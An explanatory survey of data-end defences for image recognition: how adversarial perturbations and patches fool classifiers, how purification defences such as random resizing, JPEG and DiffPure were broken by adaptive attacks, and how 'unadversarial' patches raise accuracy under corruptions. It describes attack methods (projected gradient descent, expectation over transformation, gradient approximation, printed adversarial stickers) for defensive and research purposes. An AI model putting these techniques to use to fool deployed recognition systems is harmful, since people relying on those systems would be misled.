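# Data-end defences for image recognition: patches that help models resist corruptions and attacks, and where they fail

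## Background: how image recognition fails and where a defence can act

A data-end defence makes an image-recognition system more reliable by changing its input without changing the model. One kind is a printed patch, a computer-generated coloured pattern stuck on or around an object. A model fed by a camera then recognises the object more often, even in snow or under a deliberate attack. Researchers developed such patches mainly between 2020 and 2023, taking most of the mathematics from earlier work on making recognition models fail. Making a helpful patch is largely the reverse of making an attack, so how these models fail explains much about how the patches work.

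### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The image is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It computes a raw score for each class. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns them into probabilities. Research in this field often uses two collections of labelled images, ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes such as "tiger" and "toaster", and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and images 32 pixels wide.

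To set the weights, engineers need a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. Course slides from Western Washington University describe it as "a measure of how much we dislike this classifier". The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If a picture of a tiger gets "tiger" with probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at probability 0.01 it is 4.6. Cross-entropy is more useful for training than a count of mistakes because, as slides from UC Berkeley point out, the count stays flat under small changes and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss does show this. It has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, until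 the loss stops falling.

The same method can compute a gradient for the pixels as well as the weights. This gradient measures how much the loss would change if, for example, a pixel were slightly redder. An attacker uses it to raise the loss, while the maker of a helpful patch uses it to lower the loss.

Object detection is harder than classification. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on Meta's image model of that name, describes detection as putting a box around every instance of certain predefined categories and giving each box the right category. A detector can therefore miss an object or mislabel one it finds.

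### Damage that nobody designed

Snow, fog, blur and sensor noise are common corruptions: damage to an image that nobody designed to fool the model. The standard test for them comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took ImageNet's validation photographs and damaged them by software in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (as from bit errors)
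- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness
- digital: changes of contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Together these form ImageNet-C, and CIFAR-10-C is built the same way from the smaller CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmarks are meant to test how a model handles corruptions it was not trained on. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning a network on one kind of blur did not protect it against other kinds.

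The score, called the mean corruption error, compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an early deep network. For each corruption type, one adds up the model's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet. The score is the average of these ratios over the 15 types, times 100. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard network that the main patch papers also use, scored 76.7. Its error on clean images was 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, so it had cut the clean error by almost half but the corruption error by less than a quarter. The newer networks had hardly improved in how much accuracy they lost when the images got worse.

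All results measured this way are limited because the corruptions are simulated on finished photographs. Simulated snow, for example, only approximates real snow on a sign.

### Damage designed to fool the model

Lecture notes from MIT show a picture of a pig that a classifier labels as an airliner after someone has added noise too faint for a person to notice. Such noise is an adversarial perturbation. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, write the attacker's problem as

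$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$, $L$ the loss, and $\Delta$ the set of changes the attacker may make. Usually $\Delta$ contains only changes within a small budget. For example, a budget of 4/255 means that no colour value may move by more than 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises the loss and trims any change that exceeds the budget. A few rounds are often enough to change the prediction completely.

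A rough calculation shows why such a small change affects the loss so much more than random noise of the same size. Suppose all 150,528 input numbers affect the loss equally strongly, some upward and some downward. Random noise pushes about half of them in the direction that lowers the loss, so the effects mostly cancel, and the remainder grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. An attacker who knows the gradient chooses the direction of every push so that all the effects add up. To a first approximation, the attack moves the loss about 388 times as far as typical random noise does.

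Hendrycks and Dietterich express the difference between average-case damage and a worst-case attack in two formulas. Corruption robustness is an average over corruptions $c$ drawn roughly as often as they occur in the world, $\mathbb{E}_{c}[P(f(c(x))=y)]$. Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all perturbations $\delta$ within the budget $b$, $\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$. We can infer little about the minimum from a good average. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. The two are still partly related, since Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed still made predictions much steadier under ordinary disturbances.

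How well an attacker can follow the gradient depends on their access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. For image models, the most important knowledge is the weights, which let an attacker compute the gradient exactly. An attacker without the weights often computes the perturbation on another model and relies on transfer, meaning that the perturbation also works on the target. The terms white-box and black-box also apply to people who make helpful patches.

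Faint noise has a practical weakness: the attacker has to alter the image file itself. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be faint and asked instead that it stay in one place. Their adversarial patch is a visible sticker, and they found it by solving

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log P(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

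The operator $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as rotation or resizing, and $\hat y$ is the attacker's target class. Each training step uses a different picture, position, angle and scale, so averaging over them leaves only patterns that work nearly anywhere. In the paper's demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

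Brown and colleagues also tested how much the attacker needs to know. They trained one patch jointly on five ImageNet models and tested it on the same five. They trained others on four models and tested them on the fifth. These black-box patches also worked, though a patch must be fairly large to fool an unseen model reliably in any position. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, did much worse. On a third-party phone app, the printed patch had some effect, but only when it filled a good part of the frame. Brown and colleagues argue that because a classifier must give one label to a scene with several things in it, the network learns to pick out the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They therefore expected an object detector to report a toaster where the patch is and still detect everything else.

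Large colour changes make a patch visible, but they also help it survive printing. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of over 100 studies, describes how a computed pattern degrades before it reaches a model. Printing loses some of the pattern, depending on the printer's resolution and even the paper. Photographing it loses more, depending on the lighting, weather, angle, distance and camera quality. A perturbation confined to a few colour steps may not survive these losses. A patch can use the full range of colours, so it can lose far more and still work, which is why most physical attacks now use patches instead of faint noise.

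### How models stood in 2025 and 2026

Larger models and more training data have helped a good deal with common corruptions. Among the encoders compared in the *DINOv3* paper, DINOv3 had the best ImageNet-C score, 19.6 (lower is better), while its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 24.1. DINOv3 also reached 88.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures.

The models most people now use are vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, and their weak spots are less predictable. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models on 49 kinds of alteration. On a test of visual perception, most mild corruptions reduced accuracy by a point or less. But mild glass blur reduced it by 8.1 points on average, while a strong change of brightness reduced it by only 1.6. The worst alterations, such as a crude enlargement of the image, reduced it by up to 34 points.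 Evidently, how bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

Newer and larger systems show a similar mixture. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), moderate noise did not measurably change the accuracy of GLM-5.3, a large language model with an added vision component. The strongest noise tested lowered its accuracy by about 19 points, though little of the picture is left at that level. Accuracy on fine distinctions falls sooner. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports how accurately a simple classifier could identify bird species from two models' internal features. Under the heaviest blur, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 70.5% with features from Qwen2.5-VL, and from 69.4% to 40.0% with those from InternVL3.

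Models do worse against deliberate attacks. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that subtly altered images still misled production models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, with success rates of 22% to 100% in their main tests.

The best-studied remedy is adversarial training, which means attacking the training images and teaching the model to label them correctly. It reduces errors under attack but doesn't eliminate them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) selected four of the strongest ImageNet classifiers trained this way. The best correctly labelled 79.7% of clean images and 62.3% under attack with a budget of 4/255.

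Reznik and colleagues then generated 1,008 images on which pairs of these classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance, partly because the images were built to find each model's errors. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Resistance to small perturbations evidently does not make a model categorise images as people do, so a pattern can still count strongly as "toaster" for the model and look like nothing in particular to a person.

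### Where a defence can act

A camera captures an image of an object in a scene, and a model uses that image to make a prediction. A defender can intervene at several points in this process.

The most familiar defences change the model, through adversarial training or training on artificially varied images. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, call these model-end defences, and use "data-end" for defences that change the input and leave the model as it is. Some data-end defences alter the image after capture, by resizing it at random or using a second model to clean it. Others alter the object before it is photographed. In an example from the paper, a model misreads a traffic sign as "Turn Right" in snow, but reads it correctly in the same snow when the sign has a patterned border around it.

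At the data end, software that cleans images can treat every picture, including pictures of objects nobody has prepared, but it can only use the information that remains after snow and the lens have degraded the image. A patch adds information before that loss occurs, but someone must reach the object beforehand and know what it is, because each patch is made for a particular class.

Training a model to be more robust takes extra computing time and can make it less accurate on clean pictures, which is one reason to look for defences outside the model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack and 73.1% on clean pictures, 8.5 points below ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model, which scored 75.3% under attack,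 scored 93.6% on clean pictures, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. Training against ordinary damage can also reduce accuracy. Salman and colleagues cite work in which making CIFAR classifiers robust to JPEG compression made them significantly less accurate on undamaged pictures. NIST notes that most defences against attacks, of whatever kind, have been observed to work but not proven to, so a new attack may defeat them.

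Sometimes the object is easier to change. Salman and colleagues give the examples of a drone operator who owns the landing pad and a roboticist who can alter the look of the parts a factory robot must recognise. In both cases the designer also controls the model and can compute a pattern with full access to its weights.

In other cases the model belongs to somebody else. A road authority, for example, puts up signs but cannot retrain the software in the cars that pass them. It can change the signs, but without access to the cars' weights, it would have to compute the patches on other models. Whether drivers benefited would depend on how well the patches transferred to the models in the cars.

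## Cleaning or transforming the image after capture

A defender without access to the object can still change its image before it enters the model. The system then computes $f(g(x))$ instead of $f(x)$, where $g$ is an added processing step.

Many of these defences did well in their developers' tests but much worse when other researchers retested them, because the retests used stronger adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss through both $g$ and $f$, and many processing steps make this gradient random, undefined or very demanding to compute. A tester who follows a bad gradient will find few successful attacks even if many exist.

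### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed randomly changing the size and position of each image. The software enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then adds a border of zero-valued pixels, with a random width on each side, to reach 331 by 331. The model classifies one of the 12,528 possible versions of each image.

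Attacks that refine a perturbation over many steps fit it to the exact position of every pixel, so a small shift can ruin it. In one test, such an attack reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, to 2.6%. Enlarging the attacked images by one pixel restored it to 97.8%. Attacks that take one large step produce cruder perturbations, which small shifts disrupt less. Against the largest of these, the full defence raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%. On clean images, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the network.

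Xie and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it and targeted 21 fixed versions of each picture at once. Inception-v3 scored 62.9% against the strongest many-step attack and 32.8% against the largest one-step attack. They considered an attack on all 12,528 versions "computationally impossible".

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that the attacker needs only a sample of the versions. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

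$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{t}[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{t}[\nabla f(t(x))]$$

A few random versions $t(x)$ at each step are therefore enough to estimate a direction that works on nearly all such versions. This technique, called expectation over transformation, uses the same kind of averaging that Brown and colleagues used to make their stickers. With a budget of about 8/255, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

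### Compression and similar transformations

Compression can remove a faint perturbation, which consists largely of fine detail, because it discards fine detail that people hardly notice. JPEG does this with fixed rules. ComDefend, a method from 2019, uses two neural networks, one to reduce the picture to a code with half as many bits and the other to rebuild a picture from the code. Either way, the model receives a picture that looks almost the same as the original, ideally without the perturbation.

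JPEG also rounds numbers, so a very small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, and the gradient through the compression is useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues got round this by running the real compression when computing the model's prediction, but computing the gradient as if the compression had left the image unchanged. This works because the compressed image is close to the original. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may take more steps, but it still succeeds.

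They tried this and expectation over transformation on five processing steps that another team had proposed for ImageNet classifiers:

- cropping and rescaling
- reducing the number of colour levels
- JPEG compression
- deleting random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly
- rebuilding the picture from small pieces of clean pictures

The best of these had kept accuracy above 60% under attack, but the new attacks reduced it to 0%. The developers replied that rebuilding the image from pieces may hold up better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the software does it. If so, the defence depends on keeping its workings secret.

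Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven appeared strong because attackers could not use their gradients directly. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly. The attacks did not reduce the 47% accuracy reported on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training, a model-end defence.

### Redrawing the image with a generative model

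A generative model learns to produce new images that resemble those in its training set. Used as a purifier, it replaces the incoming image with a similar one that looks more like its training images. PixelDefend, one of the nine defences from 2018, searched near the attacked image for the version to which its generative model assigned the highest probability. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%.

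The best-known later purifier is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. DiffPure first adds noise to the attacked picture $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

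Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noising time $t^*$ increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The added noise should mask the perturbation, so that the model removes both. Nie and colleagues proved that attacked and clean images become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise increases. But with too much noise the object disappears, and the diffusion model may generate something else. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used a tenth of the full noising time.

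DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% on clean images and 70.6% under attack with a budget of 8/255. The best comparable adversarially trained model scored 65.2% under attack. DiffPure also did better against unfamiliar attacks. Against an attack that slightly bends the image instead of changing its colours, it scored 55.0%, while a model trained only against small colour changes scored 4.8%.

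These results depended on an approximate gradient. Computing an exact one requires working back through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes more memory than most graphics processors have. The approximation used for simple compression, based on the assumption that the defence leaves the image unchanged, fails too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a 2026 study of purifiers, found that diffusion models substantially change even clean pictures.

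Attacks with better gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy considerably. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) computed the gradient through a shorter process with fewer, larger denoising steps, which reduced accuracy to 46.8%, from 74.4% with the original gradient method. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) computed the full gradient by storing the intermediate images and recalculating everything else when needed, and measured 45.8%. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) also used exact gradients and measured 42.8% on 510 images. In its ImageNet test, with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, accuracy fell from the reported 40.9% to 22%, but on only 100 images.

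Some attackers had also overstated their success. Purification is random, so the classifier may get a picture wrong once by chance but right most of the time. An attack that stops at the first error counts that picture as a success. One published attack had reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues reran it and purified each attacked picture 50 times, accuracy was 61.6%. Their own lower figure already includes this correction.

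These attacks need so much computation that researchers can test them on only a limited number of images. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on a weaker purifier, with only nine denoising steps, that left it with a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. The attack ran for two days on two high-end graphics processors, each handling 16 images a day, so the result rests on about 64 images. The heavy computation does not protect a defence against an attacker who needs to alter only one image.

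### Why diffusion purification helps at all

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) found that DiffPure moved attacked CIFAR-10 pictures further from their clean originals, although Nie and colleagues had believed that it recovers the clean picture. An attacked picture was about 1.1 units from its original before purification and 3.6 units afterwards.

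Yuezhang and Wei found two other explanations for the apparent robustness. Part of it comes from randomness. Each run adds different noise, so the attacker's best direction for one run is a poor guide to the next, and averaging over runs only partly solves this problem for the attacker. The rest comes from another kind of compression, in which the purifier maps similar pictures to nearly the same output. With the random numbers fixed, the radius of a cloud of slightly altered pictures shrank from 1.0 to 0.24. An attacked picture and its clean original therefore end up close together, even though both have moved away from where they started.

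*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that DiffPure's accuracy fell to 16.8% against an attacker who knew the random numbers in advance. A real defender would draw new numbers each time, so 16.8% is too pessimistic a forecast, but the result suggests that much of the remaining protection depends on the attacker not knowing those numbers.

Researchers have responded with better purifiers. Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model on attacked pictures to remove adversarial perturbations as well as ordinary noise. Under their own strong attack, it was 4.4 points more accurate than DiffPure on average, with similar accuracy on clean pictures. They also found it much better than adversarial training against unfamiliar attacks, so that advantage of purification seems to survive stricter testing. Developers now use stronger attacks from the start.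 *NADD* (2026), for example, tests a newer diffusion defence with adaptive attacks on 512 images. However, DiffPure's re-tested accuracy against the standard attack on CIFAR-10 is 43% to 47%, well below the 65.2% that adversarial training had reached in 2022.

Speed has improved more. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use. Li and colleagues replaced its 100 denoising steps with a single step of a different kind, and accuracy under attack fell only from 45.8% to 41.4%.

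### Reinforcing the model's own guess

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, took a different approach and added a second perturbation to counteract the attacker's. Their software first asks the model for its prediction $\hat y(x)$, then looks for a change $\gamma$ that makes the model more confident in it:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\zeta} L(f_\theta(x+\zeta),\, \hat y(x))$$

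Two gradient steps are enough to compute $\gamma$, and the model then classifies $x+\gamma$. The anti-adversary lowers the loss, as the maker of a helpful patch does, but it computes that loss from the model's predicted label instead of the true label $y$. If an attack has already made the model label a pig as an airliner, the anti-adversary makes the model more confident in that wrong label.

Alfarra and colleagues reported that their method raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model under attack from 60.5% to 79.2%. They acknowledged that any perturbation that fools the original model also fools the defended one. They considered an attacker who knows the whole system the least realistic kind, because many commercial services reveal only their outputs.

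In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested this argument with an attack that uses only the model's final label. Accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. The defence does better against attackers who rely on the model's confidence scores. Against one such attack, Alfarra and colleagues measured 72.7% accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the defence and 4.8% without it. Croce and colleagues explain that the defended model is highly confident almost everywhere, so small changes to the image barely change the scores, and the attacker learns little from them. Images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who uses only the labels can find them.

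Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative process for each picture. The reported accuracy was too high for all nine. Four of them made an already robust model slightly weaker, and they took between 2 and 518 times as long as the undefended model to classify a picture. The table shows some of their results beside those of the other re-evaluations.

| Defence | Images | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy when re-tested | Re-tested by |
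|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding (2017) | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (2018) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Self-supervised purification (2020) | CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 3.7% | Croce and colleagues |
| Adaptive denoising purification (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 69.7% | 33.7% | Croce and colleagues |
| Anti-adversaries (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 66.6% | Croce and colleagues |
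| Guided diffusion purification (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 24.1% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 42.8% | Du and colleagues |

Anti-adversaries has the highest score after re-testing only because its underlying model had been adversarially trained. Adaptive denoising purification did add some protection, since the ordinary classifier it defends scored 0% without it.

### Finding adversarial patches in the image

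Because an adversarial patch is conspicuous, software can try to find it and cover it up. Segment and Complete (2021) uses a network trained to mark the pixels of a patch, extends the marked area to a complete patch shape, and blanks out that shape before the picture reaches the object detector. Adversarial pixel masking (2021) also trains a masking network, using attacks as training examples. PAD (2024) needs no such training and looks for areas whose content has little to do with their surroundings and whose image quality differs from the rest of the picture, because pasted patches tend to have both properties.

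If masking software misses an adversarial patch, the attack still works, and if it marks the wrong area, it may hide part of the object. Helpful patches, like adversarial ones, are conspicuous patterns that don't match their surroundings, so masking might blank them out too.

Another approach inserts a pattern into the image to check for an attack. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) adds a small picture of a familiar object, such as a zebra, that the detector should report. An adversarial patch that stops the detector from finding a person may also stop it from finding the zebra, so a missing zebra is a sign of an attack. The researchers tested these patterns against patches made for 19 combinations of attack method and object detector.

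An attacker who knows about the zebra could design a patch that hides the person and leaves the zebra visible. The researchers therefore propose randomly varying the inserted pattern and its position. But their main effectiveness test used a fixed zebra in the centre, so it only shows how well the method works against attackers who have not prepared for the defence. A missing zebra also only raises an alarm, and the system still has to identify what the patch was hiding.

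### Snow, blur and missing information

Most of these methods were designed to counter deliberate attacks, and there is little reason to expect them to help much in bad weather. Random resizing moves the snow along with the sign, though Wang and colleagues included it among the defences they compared with their defensive patches. Compression may smooth away some sensor noise, but JPEG compression is one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Masking is meant for a patch in one place, while fog and blur affect the whole picture. An anti-adversary raises the model's confidence without changing its label, so a sign misread in snow would still be misread.

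Diffusion purification is the most promising of these methods for common corruptions, at least for noise, which diffusion models are trained to remove. Nie and colleagues warn that it cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. These corruptions probably include some changes in brightness and contrast. Croce and colleagues mention encouraging results against common corruptions from other methods that adapt to each test image, but the work they cite adjusts the model itself, so it is a model-end defence.

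Even a perfect cleaning method would face a limit from information theory. Let $Y$ be the true class of the object and $X$ the captured image. The processing step $g$ works from $X$ without knowing $Y$, so

$$I(Y;\, g(X)) \le I(Y;\, X)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can make the evidence in a picture easier for the model to use, but it cannot add evidence about the object. This matters little for faint perturbations, which leave the object perfectly recognisable to a person. It matters a great deal when snow covers the symbol on a traffic sign. A diffusion model can draw a plausible symbol there, because it has learned what signs generally look like, but it has no way of knowing which symbol belongs on this one.

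## Computing a patch that helps a model recognise an object

The person who attaches a patch knows what the object is, whereas cleaning software does not. It is hard to turn that knowledge into a pattern that the model responds to strongly, and human intuition is an unreliable guide. Salman and colleagues give the example of painting a drone's landing pad bright yellow. This might well help the drone find the pad, but they call the choice ad hoc and cite evidence that people and neural networks tend to use different features. They therefore compute the pattern from the model.

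### Reversing the attack

An attacker searches for the permitted change to an image that makes the loss as high as possible. Salman and colleagues search for the change that makes it as low as possible:

$$\delta_{unadv} = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

This formula is the same as the attacker's, except that arg min replaces arg max. Projected gradient descent works here too, with each step going down the gradient instead of up. The result is called an unadversarial example.

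For an unadversarial patch, the set of permitted changes, $\Delta$, contains only changes inside the patch, but those changes can be as large as the designer likes. Changes are limited to the patch because, in practice, a designer controls at most the surface of an object, while the weather, the background and the camera determine the rest of the picture. A designer who controlled every pixel could write the correct label into the image without any optimisation. On a standard 224 by 224 pixel image, a patch covering 5% of the area is about 50 pixels wide and has 7,500 adjustable colour values.

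### The patch algorithm

The formula above improves a single known image, but a printed patch has to work in pictures that nobody has taken yet. The algorithm therefore makes one patch for each class and optimises it over many images of that class. For the class "tiger", it works as follows:

1. Fill a square patch with random colours.
2. Take a batch of training images and keep those labelled "tiger".
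3. Rotate, resize and shift the patch at random, and paste it onto each image.
4. Run the model on the patched images and compute the loss for the label "tiger".
5. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the patch's pixels only, leaving the photographs and the model's weights as they are.
6. Move every colour value in the patch by the same small amount, up or down, whichever lowers the loss.
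7. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling or a set number of rounds is over.

The pasting in step 3 uses a mask $m$, which is 1 where the patch is and 0 elsewhere. If $T$ is the random rotation, resizing and shift, and $p$ is the patch on an otherwise empty image, the patched image is

$$x_{unadv} = x\cdot(1-T(m)) + T(p)\cdot T(m)$$

The first term keeps the photograph outside the patch, and the second fills in the patch. Step 6 is then

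$$p \leftarrow p - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_p L(f_\theta(x_{unadv}),\, y)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its direction.

The gradient can pass through the pasting step because rotating, resizing and shifting the patch make each pasted pixel a weighted average of a few original pixels. The software can therefore calculate how much each original pixel contributed.

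Training a patch is relatively simple. Salman and colleagues went through the training images 30 times in batches of 512, but the patches converged within the first ten passes. Step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave very similar results.

### Why the placement is random

Without step 3, the optimisation could produce a pattern that works only when each of its pixels lands on a particular pixel of the image. Some adversarial perturbations are this fragile. Xie and colleagues disabled one attack by enlarging the image by a single pixel. A helpful pattern fitted to one position could fail in the same way, and a camera on a moving car rarely photographs a sign twice from the same place.

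Random placement avoids this problem by averaging over arrangements, as Brown and colleagues did for their toaster sticker. Over many steps, changes that help in most arrangements accumulate, while those that help in only one tend to cancel out.

Salman and colleagues would have preferred to keep the patch on the object, but most classification datasets don't have boxes marking where the object is. For convenience, they placed it anywhere in the image, including on the background. The patch therefore sometimes covers part of the object it is meant to help the model recognise, which makes the task harder than it would be for someone carefully attaching a sticker.

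Real-world conditions vary in more than position, angle and size. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), a study of attacks on person detectors, describes attack patches whose makers also randomise brightness, contrast and pixel noise during training. The makers also penalise abrupt changes of colour and colours that a printer can't reproduce. Salman and colleagues did none of this for their printed patches, which still helped a model recognise toys and household objects in photographs.

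### How a patch can help in snow

A small example shows why a patch can help in conditions that played no part in its training. Suppose a model is choosing between two classes for a snow-covered stop sign. It gives "stop" a score of 1 and the rival class a score of 2. The probability of "stop" is then

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^2} = \frac{2.72}{2.72+7.39} \approx 0.27$$

and the model chooses the wrong class. If a patch adds 3 to the score for "stop", the probability becomes

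$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^2} = \frac{54.6}{54.6+7.39} \approx 0.88$$

and the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.13.

The model gets the sign right as long as the patch adds more than 1. If snow also covers part of the patch, so that it adds only 1.5, the probability of "stop" is still 0.62. In clear weather, the scores might be 5 and 2 without the patch. The patch would then raise the probability from 0.95 to almost 1, which keeps the prediction the same but leaves a larger margin for bad conditions.

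Training images that the model gets wrong influence the patch's gradient much more than images it already gets right. As the score for the true class rises, the loss falls at a rate equal to 1 minus that class's probability. In the example, this rate is 0.73 for the snowy sign and 0.05 for the clear one.

In a real network, a patch may raise the scores of several classes at once, and its effect depends on the rest of the picture. How much of that effect remains in snow or fog has to be measured by experiment.

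### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Salman and colleagues tested their patches on the validation images of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which they had not used to make the patches. They pasted the patch for the correct class onto each image at a random position, size and angle, and then applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. The patch has to go on first because snow in front of a real sign would also be in front of its patch. The published ImageNet-C images are already corrupted, so the researchers had to write their own versions of all 15 corruptions to apply after pasting. Model accuracy on these versions was within 1% of accuracy on the originals.

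Neither the model nor the patches had been trained on these corruptions, apart from the routine variations applied to the model's training images. On ImageNet, a patch covering 5% of the image still raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across the corruptions. It also raised accuracy on clean images by 26.3%.

A gain of 26.3 percentage points on clean ImageNet images would take ResNet-50, the model named in the paper's main text, past 100%, because it already labels about 76% of them correctly. The appendix attributes the ImageNet results to ResNet-18, a smaller network with an accuracy of about 70%, which the same gain would raise to about 96%. If the figure is instead a relative increase for ResNet-50, the result is also about 96%. Either way, the patch removed most of the model's errors on clean images.

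Accuracy on both clean and corrupted images rose with each increase in patch size, from 1% of the image to 5%, 20% and 45%. On clean images, small patches provide most of the benefit. If a 5% patch brings accuracy to about 96%, making it nine times larger can add at most about four percentage points. Larger patches can help more on corrupted images, where there are more errors to correct. But a patch covering 45% of the image would be impractical for most objects.

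The patches also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 under all the corruptions. On both datasets, optimised patches did better than simpler ones, such as a training image of the class, and on ImageNet they also did better than QR codes.

These tests have a built-in advantage, because every image carries a patch made for its own correct class. A model could in principle score well by responding to the patch and ignoring the object. Salman and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by attaching patches for the wrong class:

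| Patch on a CIFAR-10 image | Model predicts the image's class | Model predicts the patch's class |
|---|---|---|
| Same class as the image | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Different class | 60.3% | 31.2% |

The model therefore still relies mainly on the object. The researchers attribute this to step 2 of the algorithm, which trains an unadversarial tiger patch only on pictures of tigers, so it never learns to override other objects. Adversarial patches are trained on all kinds of pictures so that they do. Even so, a helpful patch on the wrong object does considerable harm, since the model then gives the wrong answer about 40% of the time.

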